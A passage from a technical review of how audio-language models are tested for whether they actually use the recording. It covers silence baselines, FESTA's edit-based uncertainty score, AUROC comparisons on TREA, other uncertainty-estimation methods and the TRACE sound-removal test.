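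The simplest test is to replace the recording with silence and measure how far accuracy falls. *Mizar* reports this test for the small model of the same name on 9,000 questions from MMAU. The model answered 52.92% correctly with the real recordings and 44.69% with silence, a fall of 8.23 points. With an unrelated recording from the same domain, it scored 43.68%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model kept roughly 70% of its lead over guessing without useful sound.

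The questions and answer options often contain clues. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite a question from the MMAU test that asks for the source of "the moo sound". They tested eight audio-language models with no audio. On average, the models kept 65.1% of their accuracy on MMAU, 60.5% on MMAR and 72.1% on the multiple-choice part of MMAU-Pro.

Those shares include correct guesses, so they look worse than they are. On MMAR, average accuracy fell from 56.5% to 34.2%, and guessing gives 25%. The models therefore kept only about 29% of their lead over guessing.

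Questions about timing are harder to answer without the recording. In *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, He, Du and colleagues (2025) gave three models questions about recordings from several collections, but replaced the recordings with silence. The models scored between 31.2% and 35.4% on questions from TACOS, which marks when events occur, and between 64.7% and 81.6% on questions from CompA-R. Questions like those from TACOS are therefore better suited to tests that edit recordings, because answering them depends more on the sound.

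Li and colleagues found that attaching silence to a written question can itself change the answer, so Foo and colleagues left the audio out instead. The choice made little difference for Qwen2-Audio on MMAU, where the model scored 38.8% with silence in He and colleagues' test and 38.3% without audio in Foo and colleagues'. On MMAR, it scored 33.1% with silence and 26.0% without audio. The two groups also graded replies differently, so silence may not be the cause of that gap.

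The fall in accuracy doesn't show how many answers changed, because some changes are from wrong to right. In *Beyond Answer Changes*, Wang and colleagues counted the changes. When they replaced whole soundscapes with silence and asked which of two sounds was present, three models changed between 42.75% and 46.00% of their answers. A figure near 50% is about what to expect, even with all the evidence removed, because each question appeared twice, with the options in both orders. A model that was always right at first and always chose option A for silence would change exactly half its answers.

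Replacing a whole recording also can't show which part of it a model uses. Foo and colleagues cut recordings into two to five equal pieces and asked the same question about each piece. For about 96% of the questions that a model answered correctly only with audio, at least one piece was enough for a correct answer. This figure probably overstates how much a short piece reveals, because a model guessing among four options would get at least one of five pieces right 76% of the time.

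### FESTA's score

Label-changing edits are more precise because they alter only the evidence that the question depends on. In *FESTA*, Bhattacharya and colleagues combine them with label-preserving edits in a single score for each question to decide when to withhold an answer. A high score means the model's answer is probably wrong.

Let $\hat{y}$ be the model's answer to the original recording. The first half of the score compares the model with an imaginary one that gives $\hat{y}$ for every label-preserving copy. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution $q$ is from a reference distribution $p$:

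$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The imaginary model puts all its probability on $\hat{y}$, so every other term in the sum is zero. If $s$ is the share of label-preserving copies on which the real model also answers $\hat{y}$, the result is

$$\log\frac{1}{s} = -\log s.$$

For the label-changing copies, the imaginary model always gives some answer other than $\hat{y}$. Bhattacharya and colleagues treat all the other options as one, because the definition of a label-changing edit says only that the answer should differ. If $c$ is the share of these copies on which the real model's answer changes, the same steps give $-\log c$. The full score is the sum of the two:

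$$U = -\log s - \log c = -\log(sc).$$

Suppose a model keeps its answer on three-quarters of the label-preserving copies and changes it on one-third of the label-changing ones. With natural logarithms, the two parts of the score are 0.288 and 1.099, and their sum is 1.386 when added before rounding. Most of the score comes from the model's failure to change its answer when it should.

A model that responds correctly to every edit scores 0. A model that always gives the same answer has $c = 0$, so its score is infinite. A model that guesses among four options each time keeps its answer on about 25% of copies and changes it on about 75%, for a score of 1.67.

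TREA's expected uncertainty metric uses only edits that leave the correct answer unchanged, so a model that always gives the same answer gets the best possible score. It also gets the best possible entropy score, whether or not the edits changed the correct answer.

### Finding wrong answers on TREA

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the score on 300 TREA questions, 100 for each task. They measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

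$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[U_i < U_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[U_i = U_j]\right).$$

The index $i$ runs over the $n_R$ right answers and $j$ over the $n_W$ wrong ones. If three right answers have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.8 and 2.0, only one of the six pairs (1.2 against 0.8) is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so FESTA's logarithms don't affect it, and ranking the questions by the product $sc$ would give the same result.

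The researchers compared FESTA with seven alternatives, none of which used label-changing edits. The alternatives included sampling several answers to the unedited question, asking the model how confident it was, and measuring the entropy of its answers to label-preserving copies. The table gives FESTA's AUROC, then the best alternative's, for each case. In the last row, the text model Qwen2 answers from SALMONN's description of the recording.

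| | Order | Duration | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.91 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.68 |
| SALMONN | 0.86 / 0.66 | 0.76 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.46 |
| SALMONN + Qwen2 | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.81 / 0.66 |

FESTA beat the best alternative in eight of the nine cases and tied with it in the other, Qwen2-Audio on duration. This comparison gives the alternatives an advantage, because the best one varied from case to case and a user wouldn't know in advance which to choose. For Qwen2-Audio, the best alternative on order questions was rewording the question, while on duration and count questions it was asking the model how confident it was.

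The counting results are less certain than the others. Qwen2-Audio got only 21% of those questions right, so its 0.83 is based on about 21 right answers and has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The gap on order, 0.91 against 0.70, is probably too wide to be due to chance.

SALMONN's counting results show why stability alone can mislead. All seven alternatives to FESTA had an AUROC below 0.5, some as low as 0.27, so they tended to rate the model's wrong answers as more certain than its right ones. Most of FESTA's advantage here came from edits that changed the correct answer. The advantage also depended on how the score was calculated. When Bhattacharya and colleagues replaced their score with entropy, the average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.64 on order, from 0.77 to 0.67 on duration and from 0.77 to 0.43 on count.

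### Copies, cost and knowledge of the recording

The full test uses 60 label-preserving copies of each question, as in the earlier TREA experiment, and 60 label-changing ones, so a model must produce 120 extra answers per question, or 36,000 for the 300 TREA questions.

Far fewer than 120 copies are usually enough. With 20 copies, 10 of each kind, no AUROC in the table fell more than 0.04 below its value with 120. With only 10 copies, SALMONN's result on count fell from 0.66 to 0.55. Twenty extra answers may be acceptable for a medical recording, but they are a lot for a voice assistant that has to reply at once. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest running the copies through a compressed version of the model to save computing time.

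Making the label-changing copies may be a bigger obstacle. Bhattacharya and colleagues call the method unsupervised because the score doesn't use the correct answer, but making the edits can require knowing it. Their edit for duration questions replaces the longest or shortest event, so the editor must already know which event that is. Choosing which events to swap for an order question requires knowing their order. With an unfamiliar recording, the tester would need a reliable list of events, which would often answer the question directly.

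Testers can avoid much of this by editing the question instead, as the researchers mostly did for pictures. They could change "which sound came after the can?" to "which sound came before the can?" without knowing what the other sounds are, as long as the can is neither the first nor the last sound and the sounds on either side of it differ.

### When the first answer is wrong

FESTA compares each new answer with the model's first answer, not with the correct one. This is a problem when the first answer is wrong, because the edit may make that answer correct, and the model should then keep it.

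Suppose a model hears the recording of a can, a dog and a bell, and is asked which sound came directly after the can. It answers "bell", but the correct answer is "dog". The editor then swaps the dog and the bell, which makes "bell" correct. If the model now recognises the order correctly, it answers "bell" again, and the score counts this correct answer as a failure to respond to the edit.

This does no harm if the score is used to decide when to withhold an answer, because the first answer was wrong and should get a high uncertainty score. But this misleads a tester who wants to know whether the model uses the recording, because a model that responded properly to the edited copies can get the same score as one that ignored them.

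Wang and colleagues' results show how common these cases can be. After they replaced a sound with one from the other named class, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B kept its answer in 26.8% of trials. Because there were only two options, the reported accuracies can be used to split those trials into two groups. In about 15.3% of all trials, the model was right before the edit and wrong after it, which is a clear failure. In about 11.6%, it was wrong before and right after. In this second group, it may sometimes have recognised the new sound and sometimes have favoured that answer whatever the recording contained, but the unchanged answer doesn't show which.

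To avoid the problem, Wang and colleagues also calculated a selective accuracy. They used only trials in which the model was right about both the original and a copy with a different recording of the same kind of sound, and checked whether the model correctly named the new sound after the label-changing edit.

| | Trials that qualified (of 1,200) | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 971 | 81.9% |
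| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 941 | 80.1% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 891 | 73.7% |

Selective accuracy also catches a mistake that FESTA misses, because FESTA counts a change from one wrong answer to another as a proper response. However, selective accuracy requires the correct answers and leaves out the questions that are hardest for a model.

### Other ways to estimate uncertainty

Most methods for estimating uncertainty don't need edits that change the correct answer. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compared five such methods on three audio-language models. Two methods sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much the answers disagreed. A third, P(True), asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "true". The other two used the probabilities of all the tokens in the sampled answers.

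The first three methods usually did better on general questions. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMAU, their AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.64 and 0.69 for the two methods based on token probabilities. The ranking was less stable on questions designed to expose unreliable models. P(True) scored between 0.52 and 0.89 on a set that included unanswerable questions, and between 0.44 and 0.71 on a set about sounds that might not be in the recording. Disagreement among the sampled options varied less, scoring between 0.70 and 0.82 on the first set and between 0.74 and 0.78 on the second.

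In *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, Grace and Wang (2026) tested a simpler measure on four models and five benchmarks. They told each model to begin its answer with the letter of its chosen option and used the probability of that first token as the model's confidence. This measure had a mean AUROC of 0.740, against 0.708 for disagreement among ten sampled answers, and required no extra runs.

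The two studies seem to disagree about token probabilities because they measured different things. Kuan and colleagues added up the probabilities of whole answers, so their totals also depend on how the answers are worded, while Grace and Wang measured only the token that expresses the decision.

Grace and Wang also tried a cheaper relative of FESTA's label-changing half, with one extra run on silence. If $H_a$ is the entropy of the option probabilities with the recording and $H_0$ is the entropy with silence, the score is

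$$H_a - \tfrac{1}{2}(H_0 - H_a).$$

The score falls when the recording makes the model more certain. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, its AUROC was about 0.73, no better than first-token probability. One reason may be that a confident model that ignores the recording still gets a low score, because $H_0$ equals $H_a$ and the score is just $H_a$. FESTA's score for the same model would be infinite.

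First-token probability became less reliable for detecting errors when the researchers removed the audio. Its mean AUROC fell by 0.108, compared with only 0.010 when they removed the question and kept the options. The models' uncertainty therefore depends on the sound, even though many of their answers stay the same without it.

Label-preserving changes can still help find errors in a model that barely uses the sound. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Maheshwari and Raina (2026) tested TinyMU, a small model for questions about music, which scored 55.7% with the music and 50.7% with silence. Averaging its option probabilities over four orders of the options raised accuracy to 59.2%. It also ranked the errors better than either a single run or averaging over mildly altered recordings. But this method finds answers that depend on the order of the options. It can't flag an answer that the model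 takes confidently from the text, because that answer would stay the same in every order.

Neither Kuan and colleagues nor Grace and Wang tested FESTA or used TREA. Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested disagreement among sampled answers, which allows a rough comparison. For Qwen2-Audio, this method's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.76 on Grace and Wang's benchmarks. On TREA, it was 0.66 for order, 0.61 for duration and 0.49 for count. TREA therefore seems harder for this method, so easy questions probably don't explain FESTA's high scores. However, the seven alternatives compared with FESTA did not include first-token probability, which would be the natural baseline where a model's probabilities are available, since FESTA needs at least 20 extra runs.

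### Removing one sound at a time

An answer can also change for the wrong reason. If a model says that a recording contains a door creak, and becomes less sure when an editor removes the creak, it may have recognised the creak or just responded to a simpler scene. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (Zhang, Li and Du, 2026) presents a test for this called TRACE, which is unrelated to the benchmark of ten-second scenes with the same name. The test removes the sound in the question, then each rival sound in turn, and compares the results.

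The test uses a model's probabilities instead of its final answers. For a recording $x$ and a question about whether a certain sound is present, the margin is

$$M(x) = \log p(\text{present}) - \log p(\text{absent}).$$

The model answers "present" when the margin is above zero. Let $m_f$ be the margin for the full recording, $m_t$ the margin without the sound in question (the target) and $m_j$ the margin without rival $j$. The target is still there in the full recording and in every version that lacks only a rival, so all of those should have a higher margin than the version without it. The ordering criterion is

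$$H = \min\left(m_f,\ \min_j m_j\right) - m_t > 0.$$

Qwen3-Omni failed it on a mixture of a creaking door and footsteps, when the question was whether there was a door creak:

| Version | Is the creak present? | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both sounds | Yes | 3.63 |
| Creak removed | No | 2.87 |
| Footsteps removed | Yes | 0.88 |

The model was right about the full recording, and its margin fell when the creak was removed, so it would have passed a test that checked only for that fall. But removing the footsteps lowered the margin much more. The model gave "present" odds of about 18 to 1 with footsteps and no creak, and only 2.4 to 1 with a creak and no footsteps. $H$ is about -2, so no cutoff could give the right answer for all three versions.

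Zhang and colleagues made 3,456 four-second mixtures from ESC-50 clips, each with a target sound and one or two rivals. They kept each sound on a separate track so they could remove it without damaging the others. Eight models gave 18,911 correct answers to questions about the target. An answer passed the test if removing the target lowered its margin more than removing any rival did, and 6.3% of the answers failed. In 3.6% of the answers, removing the target left the margin unchanged or raised it. In another 2.7%, removing the target lowered the margin, but removing a rival lowered it at least as much. A test that measured only the effect of removing the target would have missed this second group, which makes up 42.5% of the failures.

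The 6.3% is a strict measure, so the models did not necessarily handle the other 93.7% correctly. After Zhang and colleagues removed the target, the models still answered "present" in 27.3% of cases. In most of these cases, the scores were in the right order, and a higher cutoff would have given the right answer for every version of the recording. But the cutoff that works may differ between recordings, so the problem isn't easy to fix.

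For comparison, the researchers applied the criterion to a simple detector that added up the loudness of all the sounds without identifying any. It failed 45.0% of the time. The models failed less often, from 3.2% for a retrained version of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to 15.6% for Step-Audio 2 Mini, so they were clearly doing more than adding up loudness. Higher accuracy didn't guarantee fewer failures. Qwen2-Audio had the third-highest accuracy but the second-highest failure rate.

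Removing a sound also makes a recording quieter, which could affect the margin, so Zhang and colleagues rescaled each edited version to the same overall level as the full mixture. Among answers that were correct at every target level, the failure rate without rescaling rose from 4.9% when the target was 5 dB stronger than its rivals to 8.4% when it was 5 dB weaker. With rescaling, it rose from 5.2% to 8.0%. The drop in loudness therefore explains little of the failures or of the increase.

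Failures were also more common with two rivals than with one (8.3% against 4.0%), even though the rivals' combined level was the same. Part of the increase arises because a second rival gives the model another chance to fail. When the researchers counted only one of the two rivals, chosen at random, the rate was still 6.5%.

Correct answers failed far more often for some kinds of sound than for others. In the worst fifth of the categories, 22.3% failed, compared with 0.8% in the best fifth. To check whether a few difficult clips were responsible, the researchers replaced the targets in these two groups with other recordings of the same kinds of sound. The gap narrowed from 20.9 to 15.7 points, so the particular clips explain only part of it.

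TRACE avoids FESTA's problem with wrong first answers by including only correct ones, and it needs only two or three extra runs per question. But it requires separate tracks and access to the model's probabilities, and it covers only questions about whether a sound is present. A similar test for order would have to compare the effect of swapping the two events the question asks about with the effect of moving other events.
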